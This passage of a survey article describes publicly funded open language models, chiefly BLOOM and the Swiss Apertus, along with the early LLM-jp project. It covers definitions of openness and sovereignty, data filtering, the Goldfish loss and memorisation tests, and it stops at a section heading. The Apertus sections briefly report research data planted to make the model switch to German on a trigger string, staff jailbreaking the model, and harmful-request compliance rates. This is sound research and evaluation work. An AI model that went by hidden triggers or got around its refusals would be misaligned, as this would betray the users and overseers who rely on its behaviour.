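# Publicly funded open language models: Apertus, LLM-jp, EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and Soofi

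## What "open" and "sovereign" mean for a language model, and the precedent of BLOOM

Publicly funded open language models are models that governments or public research bodies pay for, and whose makers publish enough for others to run, inspect or rebuild them. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and every chat assistant has one at its core. Companies in the United States and China make the strongest models. Since 2022, public projects elsewhere have made their own, including Apertus in Switzerland, LLM-jp in Japan, Soofi in Germany, and EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM with European Union funding. Their makers and funders tend to call them "open", "sovereign" or both, and each word has several meanings. The precedent for these projects is BLOOM, a model that a volunteer collaboration trained on a French state supercomputer in 2022.

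### How developers make a language model, and what they can publish

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. Developers first collect text from web crawls, code repositories, scientific papers and reference works. They clean it by stripping menus and advertisements from web pages, removing spam and near-duplicates, and often deleting personal details such as identity numbers. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in this corpus from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a shorter stage, post-training, in which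 they train it on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks whose solutions a program can check and reward.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. It reports that the version with 32 billion parameters was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 100 billion from long documents. These stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips used for most such training, and post-training took nine more days. At two dollars per hour for each GPU, the total cost is 2.75 million dollars, excluding the research needed to develop the training method.

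At each step a developer can publish something or keep it back:

| Step | What a developer can publish | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | The text itself, or a list of sources | Look up a document, check licences |
| Filtering | The cleaning code, the final mix of text | See what the filters let through |
| Pretraining | Training code, settings, logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way) | Repeat the run, study how an ability develops |
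| Post-training | Example conversations, preference pairs, tasks | See which behaviour the developer taught |
| Testing | Test questions, scoring code, results | Rerun the scores |
| Release | The final weights | Run the model and adapt it |

Even a published corpus does not show the order in which the model was trained on it. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models trained on Olmo 3's pretraining text, comes with 386 saved training states and that order, which lets anyone regenerate the text used at any training step.

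### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model runs on machines that its maker controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to its closed model Claude Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June 2026, after the US government had restricted its use by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restriction, but in the meantime customers had no copy of the model to run themselves.

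Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026. The model's page there, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the company's own licence. Open weights are mostly enough for people who only want to use a model. The research group Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

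Releasing a model's weights does not let outsiders read its training text. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the training material before it released the weights. An outsider can test how well the model now hacks, but cannot see from the weights alone what Moonshot removed or missed.

Olmo 3 is fully open. Its developers released nine trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the training mix they drew from it, the post-training data, the code, the logs and every intermediate checkpoint. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, with checkpoints from each major stage. The Swiss model Apertus is also fully open.

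Weights are enough to run a model, but Lin and colleagues point out that without the pretraining corpus, nobody can tell whether it worked out a correct answer or memorised it from a web page. Ettinger and colleagues also warn that training text can contain the test questions, and that in experiments on models trained on such text, meaningless rewards have improved test scores as much as real ones. A public body may also need to know whether copyrighted or personal text was used in training. With an open corpus, it can check, remove any such text and retrain the model, if it has enough computing power.

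Under Lin and colleagues' strict definition, a model is fully open and sovereign only if outsiders could derive its weights from public sources by public steps. They admit that tracing these sources has to stop somewhere, and they stop at widely used datasets. They don't settle how to treat synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote. A developer can publish such a dataset in full, but if a closed model produced it, only that model's maker controls the means of producing more. The problem arises mostly in post-training, where Olmo 3's developers, for example, used synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning.

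### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024. As the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2025) summarises it, developers must release the system on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running it. They must also provide "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one, but they need not always publish the data itself.

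What developers must provide depends on the law that covers the data. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the Initiative explains that developers must share any data they can legally reshare. They must say where to get data that others can find on the public web or buy. They must describe data that nobody may pass on, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. An earlier draft listed the original datasets as optional.

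The argument for this compromise is mostly legal. All Things Open cites the European Union's copyright exceptions, which allow developers to train on protected text but not to redistribute it, so requiring all data to be public would push European developers to break the law or use much smaller corpora. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Initiative uses the Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models, as an example. Its hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, though sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If open source status depended on sharing the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan.

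Critics answer that a model whose data is hidden is not open in any sense that software developers would recognise. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their worry that reproducibility, transparency and security suffer. A counter-proposal on the Initiative's forum, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data within a unified Open Source AI*, treats a model as the output of source code applied to "source data", which would make the data as indispensable as the code. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, raised a different objection in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. He wanted a spectrum of openness instead of the Initiative's single threshold.

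The Initiative defends its position by citing its volunteer working groups, which found that training and data-processing code matters more than the data to somebody who wants to modify a system. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker defence when somebody wants to audit a model, and the Initiative itself grants that data is important for study. A model can therefore meet the definition while a large part of its training text is undisclosed, so the definition is of little help to a government that mainly wants to check what went in. It does exclude the ordinary open-weight release. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia and the earlier OLMo models met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

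### What "sovereign" can mean

According to Lin and colleagues, openness concerns access, sovereignty concerns control, and neither guarantees the other. A company that trains a model in secret on its own machines controls it without making it open. A country without a supercomputer can download every Olmo 3 file and still be unable to rebuild the model.

Claims of sovereignty can refer to control over different things. Sometimes they mean that the model was trained in the country, though a foreign cloud company can own a data centre anywhere, and a state can own a supercomputer full of American chips. Sometimes they concern law. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses a distinction from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI between data sovereignty, which is jurisdiction over personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service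 runs and who can access it. Many projects use "sovereign" to mean that a model works well in a language such as Japanese or Estonian. This meaning is the easiest for others to adopt, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that the American chip company NVIDIA labels its own multilingual models "sovereign-ai". Sovereignty can also mean having the right and the practical ability to change the model, which depends on the licence and, for deep changes, on the data and computing power as well.

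*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) groups these kinds of control under data, compute, models and norms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* treats each kind as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. Few projects could claim full control in every respect, so the word "sovereign" means little unless the writer specifies the kind of control.

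### BLOOM

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, began in May 2021 as a research workshop planned to last one year. The company Hugging Face and a group of French language-technology researchers built it around computing time that GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, granted on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries signed up, with the most from the United States. They divided the work among 30 working groups, which covered law and ethics as well as engineering. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) argue that the project was needed because large models cost more than most researchers could afford, companies usually kept them private, and the majority were trained mainly on English text. Before BigScience, EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, was the only developer of such models outside China that was not a company.

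Training took about three and a half months on 384 NVIDIA GPUs and used 1.08 million compute hours. The model had 176 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, and covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

The corpus, ROOTS, was the more unusual achievement. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets. Participants chose and documented the sources of 62 per cent of it, partly in hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network for African languages. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, an existing web crawl, which native speakers helped to filter. Any three fluent speakers could add a language if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filter thresholds for each language, aiming to keep text written by people for people without judging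 its grammar or content.

However, the number of languages in BLOOM's training corpus overstates how well it covered them. English made up about 30 per cent of the bytes, while Kikuyu had some 360 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel. The imbalance shows in BLOOM's translations, which scored 45.6 from French to English but 1.3 from Swahili to Yoruba on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

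Access to ROOTS was also limited. BigScience put 223 of the 498 datasets online for people who accepted its ethical charter. It held back the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original holders, and invited researchers who needed them to apply through a form. It had asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. By the standard of Olmo 3 this is partial openness, though the documentation was far better than was usual in 2022, and BigScience released all its processing tools.

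BLOOM's licence kept it from qualifying as open source with the Open Source Initiative. BigScience published its code under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but wrote a separate Responsible AI License for the weights, which is free of charge and sets 13 restrictions on use. The restrictions also apply to models that others derive from BLOOM. The Open Source Initiative rules out models with such limits on fields of use, whatever their purpose. Its volunteers listed BLOOM among the models that would probably pass if their terms changed, despite the 275 missing datasets.

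In 2022 BLOOM performed about as well as its size suggested. On a set of English language-understanding tasks, it was generally behind OPT-175B, Meta's model of the same scale, when the prompt contained no example, and level or ahead when it contained one. It did better than OPT at summarising in several languages. But its design was already becoming outdated during training, when DeepMind researchers published new estimates of how model size and training text should grow together. These favoured smaller models trained on far more text. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which brought the total to 366 billion, or about two tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. In February 2023, about seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta reported that its LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's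 size, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. BLOOM had set out to match GPT-3, though Meta did not make the same comparison with BLOOM.

BigScience saved and published checkpoints during BLOOM's training, and researchers still use them. *ULPack* (2026), for example, tests a method for compressing series of checkpoints partly on BLOOM's.

Later public projects have kept much of BigScience's arrangement, in which a state or the European Union lends supercomputer time and a consortium of researchers does the work and documents the data. They have moved away from its model size and licence. The largest of the first Apertus models has 70 billion parameters, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) distributes its weights under Apache 2.0 and lists every training dataset for download. In a thread about *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, however, one participant argues that its separate use policy, which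 obliges users to indemnify the two universities behind the model, may add a restriction that the open source definition does not allow.

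## Apertus: the Swiss model trained only on openly available data

Apertus (Latin for "open") came about in much the same way as BLOOM, but its developers set a stricter rule for data. They would train only on text that anyone can obtain, and exclude large websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away.

### Who built it and what they released

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, in a joint programme called the Swiss AI Initiative. According to *Apertus*, EPFL's announcement of the release on 2 September 2025, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours on its supercomputer Alps, some of which went to research on other, more specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also funded the work, as did Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company. *Democratizing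 Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first version, estimates that the main run of the largest model took about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures, downtime and the loading of weights. At two dollars an hour, the rate Olmo 3's developers assumed, that run would cost about 12 million dollars.

The partners published models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each as a base and an instruct model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. They also released the training code, intermediate checkpoints, the post-training data and the scripts that rebuild the pretraining corpus. The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, although it had first planned for nine trillion. The corpus covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English. A conference version of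 the report, also called *Apertus*, appeared in July 2026.

The amount of training text varies widely by language. Most of the non-English text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages. Russian, Mandarin, German, Spanish, Japanese and French make up 60 per cent of its documents, while some 1,770 smaller languages share 2.4 per cent. The team kept roughly these proportions. It also gathered 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, including court decisions, parliamentary debates and texts in Romansh, the fourth national language, but left all of it out of pretraining to keep the model as neutral as possible. The team therefore used dedicated Romansh data only in post-training.

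Both models are dense and broadly follow the design of Meta's Llama, but with a new activation function (the formula each layer applies to its signals) and a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights to reduce errors). In a trial with 3 billion parameters, the new recipe reached the same training loss, or average prediction error, as a well-tuned Llama design with 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens. The team then trained on the opening part of the data used for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, and the new recipe matched OLMo 2's 7B model with 30 per cent fewer tokens. Pretraining used sequences of 4,096 tokens. Further training on 225 billion tokens, with a larger share of long documents, extended the length to 65,536.

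### Which text the team left out

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to say which crawlers may fetch their pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when crawling. A newspaper that began blocking AI crawlers in 2024 may still find its 2018 articles in a training corpus because an older crawl had already collected them.

The Apertus team applied websites' newer crawler blocks retroactively. It took the websites that had contributed the most text, a million for English and a million for other languages, and checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 for blocks on a list of AI crawlers. The list included OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, the public archive behind most web corpora. If a site blocked any crawler on the list, the team removed all its text from every crawl from 2013 to 2024.

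This cut the main English dataset from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, a loss of about 8 per cent, and FineWeb-2 from 47 to 45 trillion, a loss of about 4 per cent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no figures for single languages, but they note that the non-English losses fell mainly on the larger European ones. GPTBot met the most refusals. Sites that blocked it account for about four fifths of the removed English documents that the team lists and three quarters of the others. (The listed documents contain far less text than the filter removed, so they are presumably a sample.)

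The team treated website owners as consenting unless it found an opt-out. It did not check sites outside the top million, and it kept the text where it could not find a robots.txt file, for instance because a site had gone offline. Opt-outs applied to websites rather than individual works, so a copy of a blocked article on another site could stay. BigScience had asked some owners for permission, but this is much slower and would hardly be possible for trillions of tokens.

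The next filter targeted personal information. It replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral placeholders, but did not cover names, street addresses or telephone numbers. The team did not apply it to code or mathematics, because too many harmless strings there look like personal data.

To find toxic text, the team trained classifiers for nine languages on examples that outside annotators had marked for racism, sexism, religious hatred, contempt for disabled people, or violence. It then removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest scores in each language, regardless of how toxic that language's web pages were overall. Much of the English text did not go through this filter because the team exempted two datasets that other developers had already selected for educational value. These datasets supplied all the English web text in the first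 stage of pretraining and in the last two.

The licence rule applied to code and post-training data. The code came from collections of permissively licensed GitHub projects, one of which had also removed files whose authors objected. For post-training, the team dropped any dataset whose licence was unclear, forbade commercial use, or required derived works to carry the same licence. It also checked whether the makers of combined datasets had wrongly relicensed the parts. For ordinary web pages, the team checked only for opt-outs, so a copyrighted page could stay in the corpus if its owner had not blocked AI crawlers. "Openly available" here means that anyone can read the page, not that its owner has licensed it.

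### What the filters cost in performance

In a separate study, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025), members of the same team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers lowered scores in specialised fields such as biomedicine. This is probably because the web repeats general facts in many places, while a few publishers hold much of the specialist literature. The models were far smaller than Apertus, and the study covered only opt-outs as of January 2025, so the losses would grow if more sites opted out.

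The licence rule in post-training reduced performance more. The team fine-tuned a checkpoint of the 8B model on Tülu 3, a public post-training mix from the Allen Institute, once with the licence filter and once without. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the filter lowered the average over 13 benchmarks by 5.8 per cent, though the individual scores in their table give a fall closer to 7 per cent. The whole loss comes from two versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The score on the stricter version fell from 51 to 25 per cent, while the other eleven scores together barely changed. On six multilingual benchmarks the average fell by 4.3 per cent. The team accepted the lower scores for the sake of compliance.

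### The Goldfish objective

A language model can recite passages from its training text word for word, which may infringe copyright or expose personal data. Developers of closed models can block such output with filters, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without them. Fine-tuning can also undo training that taught a model not to recite. The Apertus team therefore changed pretraining itself, adapting an earlier method called the Goldfish loss.

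In ordinary pretraining the loss is the average, over all tokens in a stretch of text, of how badly the model predicted each one. The Goldfish loss averages over only some of them:

Loss = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. A token with Gᵢ = 0 still serves as context for later predictions, but the model is not trained to predict it.

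The software must drop the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model would learn from one copy the words it missed in another. Hernández-Cano and colleagues in one place call the mask random, but the algorithm they print is deterministic. Before training, they fill a table with random numbers between 0 and 1. For each position, the software multiplies the identification numbers of the preceding 50 tokens, divides the product by the size of the table, and uses the remainder to pick an entry. If that entry is below 1/k, with k = 50, the software drops the token. This removes about 2 per cent of tokens, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. The same 50 tokens always lead to the same entry, so identical copies of a passage lose the same tokens.

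Suppose that 128 web pages carry the same 500-token story, which contains the words "she climbed the stairs and lit the lamp", and that the 50 tokens before "lamp" point to the entry 0.013. Because this is below 0.02, "lamp" is left out of the loss in all 128 copies. The model can still learn from the story what comes after "lamp", but it never learns from it to write "lamp" after "lit the". When prompted with the opening of the story, it has to choose this word from its general knowledge of English, and "lantern" or "candle" would fit as well. A wrong word also changes the context for everything that follows.

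A story of 500 tokens has about ten such gaps. A model with a 50 per cent chance of guessing each one would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If the missing words were obvious and the chance were 90 per cent, it would succeed about once in three. The method therefore makes recitation unlikely but not impossible, and it protects predictable prose least.

The team tested whether these gaps harm the model's abilities by training pairs of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, one of each pair with the Goldfish loss and one without. The two models scored about the same at 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the Goldfish model did slightly better on nearly every test at 8 billion. However, the 8B Goldfish model's recall still rose slightly for the passages it had seen most often.

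### Testing for memorised text

To measure memorisation, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the first 12 trillion tokens of the corpus. It included each passage between 1 and 128 times and held others back for comparison. It then gave the finished base models the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The team scored the match with Rouge-L, the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, as a share of the original. Unrelated texts also score well above zero because they share many common words.

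For the 70B model the scores were:

| Times the passage was in the corpus | Model always picks the likeliest token | Model picks at random among likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 |

Passages that appeared 128 times in the training data thus scored almost the same as passages that never appeared in it. The right-hand column is needed because a model that always picks the most likely token tends to repeat itself, and repetitive text scores low for reasons unrelated to memorization. With random sampling, the generated text was nearly as varied as the originals, and the scores stayed low.

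The averages hide a few clear failures. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from famous works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The web holds many copies of these works with small differences, such as different line breaks or an extra space that changes how the software splits a word into tokens. A single different token changes the product of the 50 numbers, and therefore which tokens drop out. The model then learns the words missing from one copy by training on another, until it has memorized the whole passage.

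This weakness also matters for song lyrics and news agency reports, which circulate in many slightly different versions, some of which are under copyright. Since Gutenberg contains only older books, the test does not measure how much of this material Apertus can recite. The team also found high scores for tables, recipe lists and contents pages, but attributed these to the model having learned a standard layout. Among the passages the model remembered best, those planted in the first nine trillion tokens scored higher than later ones, although the two sets came from different texts and may have differed in difficulty.

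The team planted other material for research, because academics can seldom control a training run of this size. This material included strings of random tokens, invented personal details, reports of fictional events and falsehoods about Pokémon characters. It also included conversations designed to teach the model to reply in German whenever a certain string appears. The Swiss AI Initiative has published all these texts, so outsiders can test whether the planted behaviour remained after post-training.

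### Post-training and the Swiss AI Charter

Post-training began with about four million example conversations and tasks in 149 languages. More than half were for languages other than English. The largest sets for these languages were 1.3 million conversations in eight widely spoken languages and 884,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia in many more. Smaller sets covered African languages, Swiss German dialects and Romansh, which had about 46,000 examples in its six written forms. The team also checked the examples for overlap with the benchmarks it planned to use, and removed translations of hundreds of test problems.

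In the next stage, the team trained the model to produce better answers. Apertus generated ten answers to each prompt, and other models supplied more. A scoring model rated them all, and each answer's reward was the fraction of Apertus's own ten that it beat, so an answer better than nine of them earned 0.9. Training then made answers with higher rewards more likely. For factual and technical prompts, the team used an existing scoring model.

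The team used a separate process for contested topics because existing scoring models reflect general ideas of a good answer but little of what people in a particular country want from a chatbot. It therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles on how a model should behave, which draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. Several articles would suit any chatbot, such as those on accuracy and refusing dangerous requests. Others are recognisably Swiss, such as Article 7, under which the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, and favour decentralised solutions and careful steps over abrupt change.

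The team used the Charter to score answers to contested prompts, and the scores became the rewards for training. To find these prompts, the team had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sort several hundred thousand prompts by whether a person's political or moral outlook would shape the answer. Its sorting agreed with volunteers' labels 73 per cent of the time, though the volunteers were unanimous on only about half of the items. The team added prompts from two existing collections to those marked as contested, for a total of 72,698. Several Llama and Qwen models then answered them, some while playing invented people with various backgrounds and one as a character based on the Charter. Qwen3-32B, given the full Charter, scored each answer from 1 to 9 and compared the five best in pairs.

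To see whether the public would accept these principles, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through an online panel and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. In about 97 per cent of responses, excluding neutral ones, participants said that chatbots should usually or always follow the principle. Agreement was lowest, at 93 per cent, for the article against giving professional advice in fields such as medicine and law. But each question presented one article on its own, and few people object to accuracy or courtesy in the abstract. Participants did not judge answers to a contested question, where the articles may conflict. A preference for gradual change and local decisions is also a political position, even if most Swiss people share it.

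The team also tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B repeatedly make a good answer worse, for instance by adding errors or leaving out parts, and checking whether the scores fell with each step. This shows that the judge can detect sloppy work, but not whether a Chinese company's model applies Swiss ideas of neutrality as intended, or how closely the finished Apertus follows the Charter. The Swiss AI Initiative describes the Charter as a first version and plans to open it to wider public revision.

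### Safety tests

For safety, the team relied mainly on filtering the pretraining text, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals by training it a little further. The team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and left that to whoever runs the model.

The results reflect this choice. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with a standard set of harmful requests. On its mix of plain requests and jailbreaks, the 70B instruct model complied in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 22.5 per cent for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B, 6 per cent for the European EuroLLM 9B and 39 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On the plain requests alone, Apertus complied in 10 per cent of cases, close to OLMo 2's rate.

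Developers test safety mostly in English, so switching to another language can sometimes get around a model's refusals. The team compared 12 languages using the LinguaSafe benchmark and found no such gap. The 70B model did no better in English than in Bengali or Thai, but it did not do well in any of the languages. Its scores ranged from 38 to 58, where lower is better, while open-weight models had scored between 21 and 45 on a roughly similar measure. The test also covered only 12 of the 149 languages in post-training.

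Staff then tested the models by hand. They first jailbroke Apertus and asked about improvised weapons, to see what information it would give if it did not refuse. They judged its answers too incomplete to be more useful than other easily found sources. The model usually declined to make claims about private individuals, though less reliably when a name resembled that of a well-known person. It also resisted confirming dangerous medical myths, but less strongly in languages with less training text. The team judged that this should not delay the release but needed more systematic work.

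### What went wrong in training

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also describe their failures, in more detail than companies usually do. To save time, they switched the 8B model partway through training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Training sped up by 26 per cent and the loss barely rose, but after another 300 billion tokens the loss jumped. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and finished in 16-bit. In later experiments with a modified design, some of the same researchers got 8-bit training to run stably.

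The 70B model had a less visible problem. Near the end of pretraining, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, and this normally produces a clear improvement. The 8B model did improve, but the 70B model hardly did. The team mainly attributes this to a learning rate that was too low from the start. It peaked at about a tenth of the smaller model's rate, and the team had no time in its schedule to test other values at full scale. This may partly explain why the 70B model beats the 8B model by less than is usual in other model families, though the team does not make that connection.

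Much of the other trouble came from the computing system. Slow file storage and a fault in NVIDIA's driver software made early runs slow down unpredictably, and a fault in the Linux kernel crashed whole nodes. Engineers at CSCS and the suppliers fixed or worked around these problems. After that, training was unusually stable, and the team had to roll back the 70B model only once, probably because of a hardware failure. The team now estimates that repeating the 70B run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

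### Apertus Mini and version 1.5

*Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the Swiss AI Initiative's project website as of June 2026, announces Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. The team made them from the original 8B model by distillation and quantisation. In distillation, a small model is trained to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token, so it learns more from each text than it would from only the token that actually followed. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. The small models were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. According to one model's documentation, as copied by the hosting company FriendliAI in *Apertus v1.1 4B*, they reuse the data of the original release, so the 2025 report covers their sources as well.

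Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, project co-leader Martin Jaggi says the release builds on the first version and is not an entirely new model. It accepts images and sound as well as text, and is better at following instructions and working with outside tools. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the official description of the smaller model, users can switch on a mode that makes the model reason before answering. The model can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

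EPFL's account does not mention how much further pretraining went into the new version. The Swiss web agency Liip, in a post on *Apertus 1.5*, gives 2 trillion tokens for the 70B model. *Apertus v1.5 8B Text*, a text-only edition by an outside developer, gives 4 trillion for the 8B model. If both are right, the 8B model trained on about a quarter more text than in 2025 and the 70B model on about an eighth more.

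It is less clear whether outsiders can examine version 1.5 as closely as the first. Its list of training datasets shows where the material came from, but the 2025 report also explained how each filter worked, how much it removed, what it cost and where it failed. Those filters dealt with text, so an auditor would need the same details for the images and sound. The Swiss AI Initiative says it respected opt-outs, even retroactively, "where possible", but does not define the limits in that description.

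The project has also softened its summary of these efforts. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative headed that section of its website "Compliant at Scale" and said it had built Apertus to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. By November, in the later version of the site, *Open weights, open data, open science*, the section was headed "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentioned the AI Act. The June text said that the model "respects opt-outs, removes PII, prevents memorization" (PII is personally identifiable information), while the later one refers to "a range of innovative techniques" for doing these things. Neither version explains the change, but the new wording fits the team's own results better, since the search for personal data covered only three kinds and the model could still recite Keats.

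## LLM-jp: Japan's open research community and its models

The Apertus team described its mistakes in a report after finishing its first models. LLM-jp, a Japanese research community that started two years earlier, committed from the beginning to publishing its failures along with its models. It has kept that commitment fairly well, though for a time it put a restrictive licence on its largest model.

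### From a study group to a national centre

LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 researchers in natural language processing. According to the project's first paper, *LLM-jp* (2024), they were concerned that a few companies controlled the strongest models and no longer disclosed how they built them. Japanese also made up only 0.11 per cent of GPT-3's training text. The group decided to build Japanese models and publish everything, including models, training text, tuning data, tools, discussions and failures, for commercial as well as academic use. Anyone who accepts this policy can join.

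LLM-jp's membership passed 1,500 by June 2024 and 2,600 by the end of March 2026, according to *Release of New Japanese LLMs* by the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo that organises the community. In April 2024 NII opened a research centre for language models with money from the education and science ministry. Membership doesn't show how many people build the models. *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC* (Kurohashi, 2025), slides by NII's director, counts about 20 project researchers and 50 graduate students working as research assistants.

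LLM-jp began with three working groups, for the corpus, the model, and tuning and evaluation, and each passed its output to the next. In August 2023, for example, the corpus group delivered its text to the model group, which asked for a selection of the best 27 billion tokens to use at the end of training. By 2026 there were nine groups, including ones for safety, dialogue and robotics-style interaction with the real world. Professors from five universities and NII lead them. In the early years the groups met online every week, and the whole community met monthly, in person and online, to hear their reports.

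LLM-jp has no supercomputer of its own, so its members pool grants of computing time, and each generation of models has run on different machines:

| | 13B | 172B | LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | October 2023 | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Training tokens | 0.27 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 11.7 trillion |
| Japanese / English / code in pretraining, per cent | 48 / 48 / 4 | about 48 / 46 / 6 | about 15 / 71 / 11 |
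| Computers | mdx, a cloud service run by universities and research institutes | Google Cloud, then SAKURA Internet | ABCI 3.0, a national supercomputer |
| Post-training | Example answers | Example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers | The same two steps, with written-out reasoning |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Its own terms, with restrictions | Apache 2.0 |

### The 13B model

When the project started, nobody in the model group had solid experience of pretraining a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten machines. The members wanted to go through the whole process once, quickly, so they made cautious choices. They followed the older GPT-2 design because their training software could convert only models of that type into the format most users expect. They rehearsed with a 1.3B model. For training data, they relied on public text collections and used about 20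 tokens per parameter, following DeepMind's estimates.

Most of the trouble came from the mdx cloud, which had just opened and had spare GPUs. A fault in its network switches lost data sent between the GPUs. The group could not fix this in time and trained on 12 machines instead of 16. The run then stopped several times, and someone had to restart it by hand, so it took 26 days instead of about 21.

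For post-training, the tuning group turned existing Japanese test sets into instructions with answers, and machine-translated two English collections of conversations. The test sets' answers were very short, so models trained on them gave curt replies. For the next version, in February 2024, the group dropped the test sets and added Japanese instructions written from scratch by people. It also added a second step, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. A second 13B model, trained on all 16 machines, followed in April 2024 with a newer design and a new Japanese corpus.

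### The failed attempts at GPT-3's size

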